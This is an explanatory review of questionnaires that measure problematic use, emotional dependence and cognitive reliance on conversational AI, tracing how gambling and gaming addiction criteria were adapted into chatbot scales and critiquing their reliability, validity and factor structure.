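# Psychometric Scales for Problematic and Dependent Use of Conversational AI

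## What are these scales, and what do they try to measure?

Researchers use psychometric scales for chatbot use, which are questionnaires, to estimate how far a person's use of conversational AI has become uncontrolled, an emotional need, or a substitute for their own thinking. Conversational AI covers any system that replies to people in natural language, from general assistants such as ChatGPT to companion apps such as Replika. For *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* (2026), Dagnino, Fante and colleagues searched two large databases in July 2025 and found 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use, of which three were from 2023, 13 from 2024 and 21 from 2025. Almost all relied on surveys, and 20 drew their participants from colleges and universities. Researchers adapted most of the scales from older work on addiction to gaming, social media or smartphones. They disagree about what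 a high score means. Some think it reflects real harm, while others suspect that the questionnaires classify ordinary heavy use as a disorder.

### From answers to a score

Take an invented example. Ana chats with an assistant most evenings, and a researcher gives her four statements to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

- "I chat for longer than I meant to." She answers 4.
- "I have tried to chat less and failed." She answers 2.
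- "I feel restless when I cannot open the app." She answers 3.
- "I could go a week without it and not mind." She answers 2.

Agreeing with the fourth statement suggests the absence of a problem, so the researcher reverses her answer by subtracting it from 6, which changes the 2 to a 4. Her total is 4 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 13, on a range from 4 to 20. Many researchers report the average instead, here 3.25 on a range from 1 to 5. Some give certain statements more weight, though Boateng and colleagues (2018) say in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales for Health, Social, and Behavioral Research* that this usually makes little difference. Judging whether 13 is high requires a cut-off, a score at or above which researchers classify someone as a problematic user, and any cut-off needs its own justification.

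A total score is also hard to interpret without its range, and published descriptions sometimes get the range wrong. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) as 11 statements rated from 1 to 4, with totals from 11 to 55, but the highest possible total with those ratings is 44. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a four-week trial that used the PCUS, gives the range of the averaged score as 1 to 5 in most places and 1 to 4 in one. Comparing scores across studies therefore requires knowing which answer options the participants saw.

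Psychologists call each statement an item, and they call the quality behind the answers, which nobody can observe directly, the construct. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, stress that researchers infer a construct from what people report, and that it is not a real thing in itself. They also distinguish a scale from an index. Researchers who use a scale assume that one underlying state produces all the answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. An index adds up separate components that need not go together. A scale suits Ana's lost sleep and missed deadlines if both are signs of one compulsion. If they are unrelated effects of a habit, their sum may still be worth knowing, but it does not measure an underlying state.

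### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of a score. The most common statistic for it is Cronbach's alpha, which researchers can calculate from a single sitting:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how widely answers spread across people. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest, the total varies more and alpha rises towards 1. Suppose each of four items has a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5. The total then has a variance of 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10 (each of the six pairs counts twice), and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. By convention, an alpha of 0.70 is acceptable, but Boateng and colleagues prefer values between 0.80 and 0.95.

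However, alpha rises with the number of items. Twelve items that correlate at only 0.25 reach the same 0.80, which is one reason Stefana and colleagues favour the average correlation between items when they judge short scales. A high alpha also does not prove that the items measure one thing. The LLM-D12 is a 12-item scale of dependency on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with six items on tasks and decisions and six on companionship. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) gave it to 386 adults in Spain who used a chatbot almost daily or felt dependent on one. Alpha was 0.86 for the task and decision items, 0.85 for the companionship items, and highest, at 0.89, for all twelve together, even though the team treats the two halves as different constructs in its own analysis.

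To measure test–retest reliability, researchers give the same people the scale twice, some time apart, and correlate the two sets of scores. A low correlation may mean that the questions are unreliable or that the people changed in between. The second explanation is hard to rule out because chatbot habits are only a few years old.

### Validity

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the named construct for a given purpose. A questionnaire meant to measure dependence on conversational AI could give Ana the same score every month but actually measure her enthusiasm for new gadgets.

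Some of that evidence comes from the content of the questions. Scale builders ask experts, typically five to seven, whether the items cover the construct and nothing outside it. They also ask likely respondents to think aloud while answering, which reveals wording that people misread. A scale of problematic use with no item about harm to daily life should fail at this stage, even if its alpha is high.

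Researchers then check whether scores correlate with measures of related things (convergent evidence) and have little correlation with measures of different things (discriminant evidence). Tran and colleagues found that people who scored higher on either half of the LLM-D12 also scored higher on a short internet-addiction test and trusted their chatbot more. Enjoyment of effortful thinking, called need for cognition, had little or no association with either half. This can be read in the scale's favour, since it suggests that the LLM-D12 doesn't just measure dislike of mental effort. It is also slightly awkward, because one might expect people who rely on a chatbot to think for them to enjoy thinking less.

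A harder test is whether a scale's scores predict important later outcomes, such as falling grades or failed attempts to cut down. Researchers can also compare a new scale with an accepted standard measured at the same time, as they might compare a depression questionnaire with a clinician's diagnosis, but no such diagnosis exists for chatbot use.

### Factor analysis and its benchmarks

Evidence about structure concerns how answers to different items group together. Factor analysis uses the correlations among all the items to infer a small number of unobserved factors that could have produced them. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher does not specify the grouping in advance. Each item gets a loading, a number that shows how strongly it is related to a factor. With a single factor, the square of the loading is the share of the item's variance that the factor accounts for, so a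 loading of 0.30 corresponds to only 9 per cent. Scale builders often keep only items with loadings of 0.40 or above. Stefana and colleagues regard exploratory factor analysis as a way of generating hypotheses.

Confirmatory factor analysis tests such a hypothesis, ideally on new people. The researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor, then checks how closely the correlations implied by this arrangement match the observed ones. Researchers commonly summarise the match with three fit indices. The table compares the benchmarks that Boateng and colleagues list with the results for the Spanish LLM-D12 and for the six-item scale of problematic use that 677 people answered in *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*.

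| Index | What it expresses | Usual benchmark | Spanish LLM-D12 | Six-item scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (comparative fit index) | Improvement over a baseline model, usually one with unrelated items | 0.95 or higher; a looser rule is 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | Mismatch with the data per degree of freedom | 0.06 or lower; above 0.10 is poor | 0.10 | 0.07 |
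| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | Average gap between observed and predicted correlations | 0.08 or lower | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The benchmarks are conventions, and the Spanish CFI of 0.91 passes the looser one but fails the stricter one. Tran and colleagues call the overall fit acceptable and discount the RMSEA because, they argue, it often looks too bad in simple models with few degrees of freedom (roughly, few independent ways in which the model could have failed to match the data). They may be right, but when they planned their sample size they treated 0.05 as close fit and 0.08 as poor fit, and the 90 per cent interval around their result, 0.089 to 0.114, lies entirely above 0.08. Their comparison of models is more persuasive, because two factors fit the answers far better than one.

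Measurement invariance is the further condition that items work the same way in different groups, or in the same group at different times. Without it, a difference between the average scores of Spanish and British users could come from how each group reads the questions rather than from how they use chatbots.

### Four things that studies often mix

Compulsive or problematic use is use that a person struggles to control and that causes distress or harms daily life. A typical item, from the six-item scale in the table, is "I tried to cut down on the use of GAI [generative AI] without success". *Moral Disengagement and Unethical Generative AI Use as the Chain Mediators*, which used the same scale, gives another item, about an urge to use the technology more and more. Neither item concerns what the person uses the technology for, so a student who cannot stop asking for help with homework and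 a man who cannot stop talking to a companion app could give identical answers.

Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot for comfort or company, and being distressed when it is unavailable. Dagnino and colleagues class the item "I would feel uncomfortable without ChatGPT" under emotional attachment. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence with statements about craving, which they took from a scale of dependence on other people and reworded to refer to a chatbot.

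Cognitive reliance means handing over thinking, learning or decisions to a chatbot, whether or not the person also seeks comfort from it. The LLM-D12's instrumental dependency subscale includes the item "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (2026) lists what each item should capture, and distinguishes using the chatbot to save effort from feeling uneasy about deciding without it. Saving effort is less worrying, since people use calculators for the same reason.

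The fourth, loneliness, is the feeling of being isolated from other people. Researchers usually measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has items such as "I lack companionship". Unlike the other three, it concerns the person's life rather than the chatbot. A widower who has never used a chatbot could score at the top of a loneliness scale, but questions about cutting down or feeling uneasy without the chatbot make no sense for him. Loneliness may lead to heavy chatbot use, result from it or be unrelated to it, and telling these apart requires measuring loneliness separately. Fang and colleagues did this, and also distinguished loneliness from how much contact people had with family and friends. Their participants began moderately lonely, averaging 2.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. After a week with the chatbot, their emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 and their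 problematic use averaged 1.20, both close to the minimum.

Some items can be mistaken for measures of loneliness because of their wording. One item in the companionship half of the LLM-D12 reads, "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone." A sociable person could agree with it after one bad evening, and a very lonely person who finds chatbots useless would disagree.

The three chatbot constructs can also occur together. Although the definitions in their 37 studies are inconsistent, Dagnino and colleagues sorted the studies into much the same three strands. They point out that behavioural addiction is a theoretical model of what has gone wrong, while emotional dependence and cognitive reliance are aspects of use that are compatible with any model. Someone may therefore use a chatbot compulsively because it comforts them or because it does work for them.

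### Diagnostic status and the order of the terms

Psychiatrists diagnose using two main reference works, the DSM-5-TR of the American Psychiatric Association and the ICD-11 of the World Health Organization. Both recognise gambling disorder. The ICD-11 also recognises gaming disorder, which the DSM-5-TR includes only as a condition for further study. Neither recognises a disorder of chatbot use, so a score on any of these scales is not a diagnosis.

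In the absence of official terms, Vasiliu proposes a pyramid. Problematic use, at the base, is a maladaptive pattern of use that comes with impaired functioning, distress or both. Dependence, the next level, is psychological reliance with frequent use and a perceived need, but not necessarily loss of control or clear impairment. Addiction, at the top, is severe and persistent, and is marked by loss of control, tolerance (a need for more and more), withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. Each level should include the one below it, but the definitions don't ensure this. A woman who feels she needs her chatbot every day, and who is content and functions well, fits the description of dependence but not that of problematic use. Vasiliu also suggests four provisional signs of problematic use: loss of control, impairment, persistence despite known harm, and emotional reliance, which the four-way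 distinction treats as separate from problematic use.

Other researchers rank these terms differently. Dagnino and colleagues quote two papers from 2025, one that treats AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction and one that treats dependence as a milder state, with effects such as poor time management. Tran and colleagues interpret the LLM-D12 with the view that dependency does not in itself imply dysfunction, though it may become a problem in particular circumstances. On that view, a person might depend on a chatbot much as others depend on their glasses, and a high score would be worrying only if something else in the person's life had gone wrong.

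## How did addiction criteria become questions about chatbots?

Most chatbot scales derive from criteria psychiatrists wrote for gambling. Researchers applied these criteria to the internet in the 1990s, then to social media and video games, and since 2023 to chatbots, often changing little except the name of the activity. Some criteria lost part of their meaning as they were adapted, which affects how to interpret a score.

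### From gambling to the internet

The American Psychiatric Association added pathological gambling to its diagnostic manual in 1980. In the 1987 revision it modelled the criteria on those for dependence on alcohol and other drugs, so the gambling criteria were already a loan. The 1994 edition, the DSM-IV, listed ten. Seven of them could apply, with some rewording, to almost any activity:

- preoccupation with gambling
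- a need to bet more and more money to get the desired excitement
- failed attempts to stop or cut down
- restlessness or irritability when cutting down
- gambling to escape problems or a low mood
- lying about how much one gambles
- putting a relationship, job or education at risk

The other three concern money: chasing losses, committing crimes to pay for gambling, and relying on others for a bailout.

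In the mid-1990s Kimberly Young, an American psychologist, turned this list into eight yes-or-no questions about internet use. Seven correspond to the general criteria, and the eighth is about whether people stay online longer than they intended. She left out the criteria about money. In 1998 she published a longer questionnaire, the Internet Addiction Test, with 20 questions about how often people behave or feel certain ways.

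Researchers still start from Young's work. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* states that dependence on generative AI has no agreed definition. It bases a preliminary definition on research into internet and phone addiction, beginning with Young's view of internet addiction as a failure to control the impulse to go online, to the point that it disrupts the person's life.

### Griffiths's six components and the Bergen scales

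Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University, proposed in 2005 that all addictions, with or without a drug, share six components:

- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to feel excited, calm or numb.
- **Tolerance:** the person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** stopping or cutting down brings unpleasant feelings.
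- **Conflict:** the activity causes trouble with other people, with work or other interests, or within the person.
- **Relapse:** the person returns to the old pattern after a period of control.

Griffiths holds that a behaviour counts as an addiction only if all six components are present. Questionnaires seldom apply this requirement. If a researcher averages six answers on a scale of 1 to 5, a person who gives three 5s and three 1s scores 3, the same as a person who answers 3 to every question.

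Cecilie Schou Andreassen and her colleagues at the University of Bergen turned the six components into a short questionnaire about Facebook in 2012. They wrote three candidate items for each component, gave all 18 to students, and kept the item for each component that correlated best with the total score. This method produces a short scale with consistent answers, but one item per component is too few to measure tolerance, for example, precisely. The later Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has the same form, with "social media" in place of "Facebook".

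The relapse item is about trying to cut down without success. Strictly, that is failed control, since a person can relapse only after succeeding for a while. In *Development and Psychometric Assessment of the Problematic QQ Use Scale among Adolescents*, Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), including Griffiths, list "loss of control" where other accounts list relapse. They justify reusing the template for QQ, a Chinese social media platform, partly by the fact that QQ did not yet have its own scale.

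### The nine criteria for gaming

In 2013, the DSM-5 proposed diagnosing internet gaming disorder when a person meets at least five of nine criteria. Seven of the nine are the general gambling criteria, reworded for games. The other two, losing interest in earlier hobbies and continuing to play despite known problems, resemble criteria for drug dependence.

The tolerance criterion changed when it was adapted from gambling to gaming. In the DSM-IV, a gambler needs to bet more money to get the desired excitement. The DSM-5 criterion for gaming is a need to spend more time playing, and it doesn't mention the effect that the person is trying to recover.

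### The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale

Sen-Chi Yu, Hong-Ren Chen and Yu-Wen Yang published the PCUS in 2024, after testing it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. According to Vasiliu, they reported good evidence for its structure, high internal consistency and good test–retest reliability. People who spent more time on ChatGPT and people with more depressive symptoms scored higher, and men scored higher than women. Vasiliu gives only the direction of these results, not their size. Part of the link with time spent arises because two of the items are about it.

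Fang and colleagues printed all 11 items in an appendix to their trial, with "the chatbot" as the object of each. The table pairs a short paraphrase of each item with the gaming criterion that has the closest wording, and shows whether that criterion was already one of the 1994 gambling criteria.

| PCUS item, paraphrased | Closest gaming criterion | In the 1994 gambling list? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant thoughts about the chatbot | Preoccupation | Yes |
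| Opening it without having planned to | None | – |
| Anxiety or irritability without access | Withdrawal | Yes |
| Spending more and more time on it | Tolerance | Yes |
| Trying to cut down and failing | Failed attempts at control | Yes |
| Losing interest in activities once enjoyed | Loss of other interests | No |
| Putting off necessary tasks | Risk to a relationship, job or education (a much milder version) | Yes |
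| Giving it too much time despite problems | Continued use despite known problems | No |
| Losing sleep over it | None | – |
| Hiding the extent of use | Deception | Yes |
| Using it to relieve helplessness or anxiety | Escape from a negative mood | Yes |

Eight of the nine gaming criteria have a close counterpart in the PCUS, sometimes almost word for word. The DSM-IV describes a gambler who lies to "family members, therapist, or others", Young asked internet users about lying to the same people, and the PCUS item on lying names "family, friends, or therapists", although few people who overuse ChatGPT have a therapist. The DSM-5 gives helplessness, guilt and anxiety as examples of moods that gamers try to escape, and the PCUS mood item keeps helplessness and anxiety.

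The exception is the most serious criterion, which a gamer meets by endangering or losing an important relationship, job or educational opportunity. The nearest PCUS item is about procrastination, which is a far more common problem and often has nothing to do with addiction. Sleep loss is a more substantial harm, but it was not among the nine criteria. The item about opening the chatbot without intending to seems closer to habitual phone checking than to any of the gaming criteria.

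Each item counts equally towards the total, so a student who puts off essays and opens ChatGPT out of habit can score as high as someone who hides his use from his wife and has given up his friends. The confusion over answer options extends to translations. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) gives the original answer range as 1 to 4 but uses five options in the Turkish version.

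### Four shorter scales

The oldest of the other main scales is the PUCAI-6, a six-item measure of problematic use of conversational AI. It comes directly from the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, with one item for each of Griffiths's components. Bo Hu, Yuanyi Mao and Ki Joon Kim used it in *How social anxiety leads to problematic use of conversational AI* (2023) and found that people with more social anxiety tended to score higher. They suggested that such people find a chatbot more comfortable than human company. All the participants were Chinese and the design could not establish cause and effect, as PsyPost's *People with social anxiety more likely to become overdependent* (2023) notes.

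Tao Zhou and Chunlei Zhang followed in 2024 with the GAA-3, which measures generative AI addiction with three items adapted from a scale of addiction to the Chinese app WeChat. Vasiliu identifies theirs as the first scientific article to mention addiction to generative chatbots. Hu, Mao and Kim had published a year earlier but used the milder term "problematic use".

Two scales concern reliance more broadly. Zhang and colleagues' AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items on compulsive use, difficulty functioning without a chatbot, and excessive trust in its answers. Morales-García and colleagues' Dependence on AI scale has five items for students and covers AI in general.

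| Scale | Source scale | Items | Factors | Sample | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUCAI-6 | Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale | 6 | 1 | Chinese users; 677 people in a later study | 0.85 in the later study |
| GAA-3 | WeChat addiction scale | 3 | 1 | Generative AI users | – |
| AI Chatbot Dependence Scale | New, for chatbots | 8 | 1 | 200 students in Paraguay (Spanish version) | 0.83 |
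| Dependence on AI scale | New, for AI in general | 5 | 1 | 528 university students | 0.87 |
| CAIDS | Interviews and seven older scales | 20 | 4 | 547, 687, 1,081 and 892 Chinese students | 0.96 in the last two samples |

The shortest scales are convenient, but researchers can learn little about their structure. Three items yield six variances and covariances, and a one-factor model requires six estimated values. The model therefore fits perfectly whatever people answer, and the fit indices test nothing. Six items yield 21 variances and covariances against 12 estimated values, which leaves nine degrees of freedom. *Dark Tetrad traits and problematic generative artificial intelligence use*, the later study in the table, with 677 people, reports only seven degrees of freedom for the PUCAI-6. The researchers must have estimated two extra values, probably to allow for pairs of items that resembled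 each other more than a single factor could explain. This makes the model's excellent fit slightly less impressive.

A scale's content also affects what its scores correlate with. Barrios, Torales and colleagues (2026) translated the AI Chatbot Dependence Scale into Spanish for *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*. Students who screened positive for anxiety scored a little higher than the rest, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for sociodemographic and academic background. They found no significant link between scores and depressive symptoms. A study with 200 participants will often miss correlations below about 0.2, so a weak link remains possible, but a strong one is unlikely, at least among these students. Trusting a chatbot too much may have less to do with depression than feeling anxious without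 it does.

Many researchers have skipped the established scales. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, ten used tools that the researchers had made themselves, and only three of those ten checked their tool with factor analysis. Eight studies did not explicitly define what they were measuring. Other researchers still adapt measures from older technologies. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* describes eight items adapted from research on internet and smartphone overuse. Four experts reviewed the items, and 32 undergraduates tried them out. Samples have grown. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, tested their scale on 19,484 Chinese pupils in grades 4 to 9, using one random half to explore its structure and the other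 to confirm it.

### The CAIDS

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, argued that existing tools borrow too much from social media and smartphone research and overlook what is distinctive about chatbots, especially cognitive reliance, which they call cognitive outsourcing. They began developing the Conversational AI Dependence Scale (CAIDS) with interviews.

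Researchers first asked 64 Chinese college students to rate their own dependence on conversational AI from 1 to 9. They then interviewed 31 students who had scored above the average of 7.88. The students described familiar features of addiction, such as tolerance and withdrawal, and two that older scales lack, cognitive outsourcing and virtual intimacy (a feeling of closeness to the chatbot).

Chen and colleagues based their interview guide on Griffiths's components and research on problematic internet use, so the interviews were less independent of earlier addiction research than they seem. They also interviewed students who already considered themselves highly dependent. The students' descriptions of addiction symptoms are therefore only weak evidence that addiction is the right model. The two new features are more informative because they did not come from the older scales.

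From the interviews and seven existing questionnaires, the team wrote 51 items in eight groups, with answers from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). They gave these to students and analysed 547 valid responses. They removed items that loaded weakly or on several factors, as well as any factor with fewer than three items. Twenty items in four factors survived:

- **Uncontrollability** covers frequent and growing use, and merges salience with tolerance.
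- **Withdrawal symptoms** are unpleasant feelings when a network fault, a time limit or a server crash prevents use.
- **Mood modification** means using the chatbot to feel better.
- **Negative impact** covers conflict with relationships and other activities, and declining social and mental abilities.

Virtual intimacy disappeared as a separate dimension, and the remaining cognitive outsourcing items became part of negative impact. The chatbot-specific features largely merged into a structure that resembles an addiction scale. The procedure may have contributed to this, because the team had written only four items on cognitive outsourcing and five on intimacy, compared with eight each on withdrawal and relapse. Losing two or three items was therefore enough to eliminate either cognitive outsourcing or intimacy as a factor.

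The original paper printed the column headings of its factor table in the wrong order. *Correction* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts negative impact first, as the factor that accounts for the largest share of the variation in answers, and uncontrollability last. This order matches the original paper's text, which gives negative impact six items and uncontrollability five.

In the second study, Chen and colleagues tested the four factors on 687 other students. The fit was acceptable by the looser conventions (CFI = 0.92, RMSEA = 0.07). Their claim that the four dimensions are distinct is less well supported. By the usual test, two dimensions are distinct if their correlation is smaller than the square root of the average share of variance that each factor explains in its own items. For negative impact that square root is 0.75, but its correlation with withdrawal is 0.77, so the two dimensions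 fail the test, although the paper reports that all four pass.

Chen and colleagues list five alphas, 0.86, 0.91, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.94, and assign the first to the total score, but the total's alpha is probably the last, 0.94. A separate reliability statistic for the four dimensions ranges from 0.86 to 0.91, which matches the first four values, and 0.94 is close to the 0.96 they found in the third study.

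The third study had two samples. In the first, of 1,081 students, more than half used conversational AI for over two hours a day. Men scored higher than women, and third- and fourth-year students scored higher than first-years. In the second sample, of 892 other students, the researchers compared CAIDS scores with sleep problems, difficulties with friends, family and studies, mental health and wellbeing. The table combines the corrected variance shares with results from the second and third studies. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

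| CAIDS dimension | Share of variance (first study) | Average score, 1–6 (second study) | Correlation with frequency of use (second study) | Correlation with depression (third study) | Correlation with wellbeing (third study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative impact | 19.75% | 3.41 | 0.21 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Mood modification | 18.51% | 3.96 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Withdrawal symptoms | 18.48% | 3.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
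| Uncontrollability | 17.67% | 4.26 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Total | 74.41% | 3.83 | 0.36 | 0.43 | −0.05 |

Scores on the uncontrollability and mood modification dimensions rise with frequent use but have almost no relationship with wellbeing. Negative impact and withdrawal are less closely related to frequency and more closely related to depression. Uncontrollability also has the highest average, well above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. This is more likely to mean that many students agree with its items simply because they use chatbots often than that the typical student in this sample has partly lost control.

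Chen and colleagues conclude that dependence predicts lower wellbeing. They base this on a regression that adjusts for gender, age, year of study and amount of use, in which the standardised coefficient is −0.14. The raw correlation between the total score and wellbeing is −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. A link that appears only after adjustment can be real. For example, frequent users may be slightly happier for other reasons, which would hide a small disadvantage for those who feel dependent. The effect is still small, and the students answered everything at about the same time, so "predicts" refers only to a statistical association.

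The links with everyday difficulties look much stronger. Negative impact correlates at 0.78 with difficulties in friendships and at 0.79 with those in the family. High correlations were almost guaranteed, though, because an item about a chatbot harming one's relationships measures much the same thing as an item about drifting away from friends. The correlation of 0.45 between negative impact and sleep problems is more informative, because the insomnia questionnaire has no items about relationships.

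### Which criteria transfer to chatbots?

The criteria of harm and conflict transfer most easily to chatbots, because their meaning does not depend on the activity. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modelled on one idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered, and he was under considerable stress. More than half of the students in Chen and colleagues' survey spent longer than that with chatbots every day, so he could not have been identified as having a problem from his hours alone. He improved after he and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly figures. He did this without giving up the chatbot, which suggests that the particular relationship mattered more than the technology.

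The criterion of failed attempts to cut down also makes sense for chatbots, but people who have never tried to cut down must disagree with the item, just like those who did so easily. Some of those who never tried may have a serious problem they haven't noticed. The item can also be easy to endorse. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe that Vasiliu cites, 65.8 per cent reported failed attempts to reduce their use, about twice the 32.7 per cent whom the researchers classified as showing addictive patterns.

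The tolerance criterion doesn't transfer well to chatbots. The PCUS item mentions only spending more time, not needing more time or getting less effect from the same amount. Consider a translator who starts by using a chatbot for emails, then finds that it can draft glossaries and check contracts. Her hours rise because the tool has become more useful to her, whereas tolerance would mean that the same use did less for her. *Is GPT Use Associated with Addiction?* (2025), a preprint about 22 graduate students who used GPT heavily for research, links their use to tolerance, withdrawal and mood modification. Many of the students also considered GPT essential for their research. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't distinguish addiction from reliance on a useful tool. A better item would measure whether people need longer conversations to get the comfort or excitement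 that short ones used to give.

Withdrawal has a similar problem. A programmer whose assistant goes offline an hour before a deadline will be anxious and irritable, but she would be equally so if her laptop broke. If another tool would relieve her at once, she is missing a service rather than craving a chatbot. No PCUS item distinguishes the two. Distress over losing a companion app is harder to interpret. When Replika removed its erotic role-play function, users reported grief, anger and a sense of loss, which Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. But people also grieve when a relationship ends, so grief alone is not enough to show addiction.

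Mood modification is one purpose of some chatbots. A person who opens a companion app to feel less anxious is using it as intended, much as people phone a friend or listen to music. The near-zero correlation between mood modification and wellbeing in the CAIDS study is consistent with this view. Using a chatbot this way is more worrying if the person has no other way to calm down, but the usual wording of the item doesn't cover that.

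Answers to questions about deception depend on what other people think of chatbots. A man may hide a virtual girlfriend out of embarrassment, and a student may hide ordinary use from parents who consider it cheating. As attitudes change, the same chatbot use could produce different scores.

Addiction criteria also leave out some possible harms. The gambling criteria had no reason to cover misplaced trust or the loss of independent thinking, because gamblers don't rely on slot machines for advice or writing. Scale developers have started to add these harms, but they often combine them with addiction symptoms in one total score, and the terms they use can mislead. Dagnino and colleagues describe a scale of dependence on large language models that separates "existential dependence", which includes withdrawal and tolerance, from "functional dependence", which means trusting what the model produces.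 In addiction research, functional dependence means dependence that impairs a person's functioning, so a clinician could easily read a high score as a sign of impairment rather than trust.

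## How is emotional dependence measured apart from compulsive use?

Scales built on addiction criteria give some idea of how hard it is for a person to stop using a chatbot, but little of what the chatbot means to them. Suppose a designer stays up until three every night asking a chatbot for one more version of a logo. He cannot stop, but he would switch to a rival product without regret. A retired woman talks to a companion app for fifteen minutes each evening and sleeps well, but she would be heartbroken if the company closed it. The PCUS would probably give him a high score and her a low one. To detect attachment like hers, researchers have adapted questions about dependence on human partners or written new ones about companionship with chatbots.

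### A scale made for human partners

The Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) has nine items about dependence on another person, typically a romantic partner. Sirvent-Ruiz (2022), who validated it, considers some emotional dependence normal and pathological only if it causes excessive suffering to the person and those close to them.

Four items form the Submission subscale, which covers adapting and giving way to the other person. The other five form the Craving subscale, which covers an urgent need for the other person together with disturbing emotional states. Fang and colleagues, who adapted the scale for their trial, name three groups of signs that mark severe dependence, which are roughly a need that resembles a drug craving ("addictive dependence"), an unhealthy tie to the other person ("pathological bonding"), and disturbed thoughts and feelings ("cognitive-affective disturbances").

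Sirvent-Ruiz tested the scale on 762 people: 212 who were emotionally dependent, 272 who had an addiction but were not emotionally dependent, and 278 from the general population. Including people with addictions lets researchers check whether the scale detects the need for a person or just a general tendency to compulsion. The items worked the same way in all three groups, so researchers can fairly compare the groups' average scores.

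Scores also agreed well with the IRIDS-100, an older and longer inventory. *Emotional Dependence and Narcissism in Couple Relationships* used the IRIDS-100's 24-item affective dependence scale, which has five answer options and a threshold of 2.45 for emotional dependence. If the options run from 1 to 5 and the threshold applies to the average, a person can be classified as dependent while disagreeing with more statements than they agree with. Researchers set that threshold for human relationships, and it has no established meaning for chatbots.

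### Replacing the partner with a chatbot

A statement about feeling "an unbearable emptiness" without one's partner is harder to answer when the partner is a chatbot. Most people in relationships have experienced a partner's absence through a work trip, a quarrel or a breakup. A chatbot is available at any hour, and many users have never been without theirs for longer than a server fault, so they have to guess how they would feel. A very dependent person who has never lost access might sincerely disagree with the statement.

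A widow who feels empty when her companion app is offline may have felt just as empty before she installed it. If so, her agreement with a questionnaire item about that emptiness would show that the app relieves her loneliness, not that it made her dependent.

When Fang and colleagues adapted the scale, they also dropped the submission half and kept only the craving items, presumably because a chatbot does not seem to require submission. But they also cite research in which dependent Replika users often saw the chatbot as having needs and emotions that they had to look after. A man who leaves a dinner early because he thinks his companion app is lonely is submitting to it, and the craving items alone could miss this.

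The craving items are also the closest to addiction. The PCUS has an item about anxiety or irritability without access, so the two scales should correlate somewhat just because their content overlaps. People may also need the chatbot for reasons that aren't emotional. In the trial, emotional dependence rose more steeply with daily use among people assigned impersonal topics than among those who chose their own, so some participants may have missed a useful adviser rather than a companion.

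In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the same five items for Chinese adolescents. They replaced references to partners with references to AI and revised items that still sounded romantic. Five experts reviewed the wording and adolescents tested it before 1,589 pupils from six schools completed the final version. The team states that it did not intend to measure addiction or problematic use.

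Cronbach's alpha was 0.946, which is very high for five items and does not fit well with the team's other results. The single factor explained 62 per cent of the items' variance on average, which implies an alpha of about 0.89. An alpha of 0.946 would require the items to correlate at about 0.78, so some of them may be near-paraphrases.

To test whether the scale measures something distinct, Yang and colleagues compared it with a measure of short-video addiction. The two scores correlated at only 0.22, and a two-factor model fit far better than a one-factor model (CFI = 0.92 against 0.47). This shows that emotional dependence on AI differs from short-video addiction, as most people would expect. The survey included no measure of problematic AI use, so it can't show whether emotional dependence differs from compulsive use of the same chatbot. The team acknowledges this gap and calls its evidence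 preliminary.

### How the LLM-D12 got its twelve items

Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-D12* that addiction criteria are a poor starting point because people may rely on a chatbot for efficiency, support or help with thinking without having a problem. They wrote 26 items on four themes from their earlier theoretical work: personal relevance, one-sided social bonds, productivity, and reliance in decisions. Two team members, who had both worked on that earlier research, judged whether the items looked suitable, which is a weaker check than review by independent experts.

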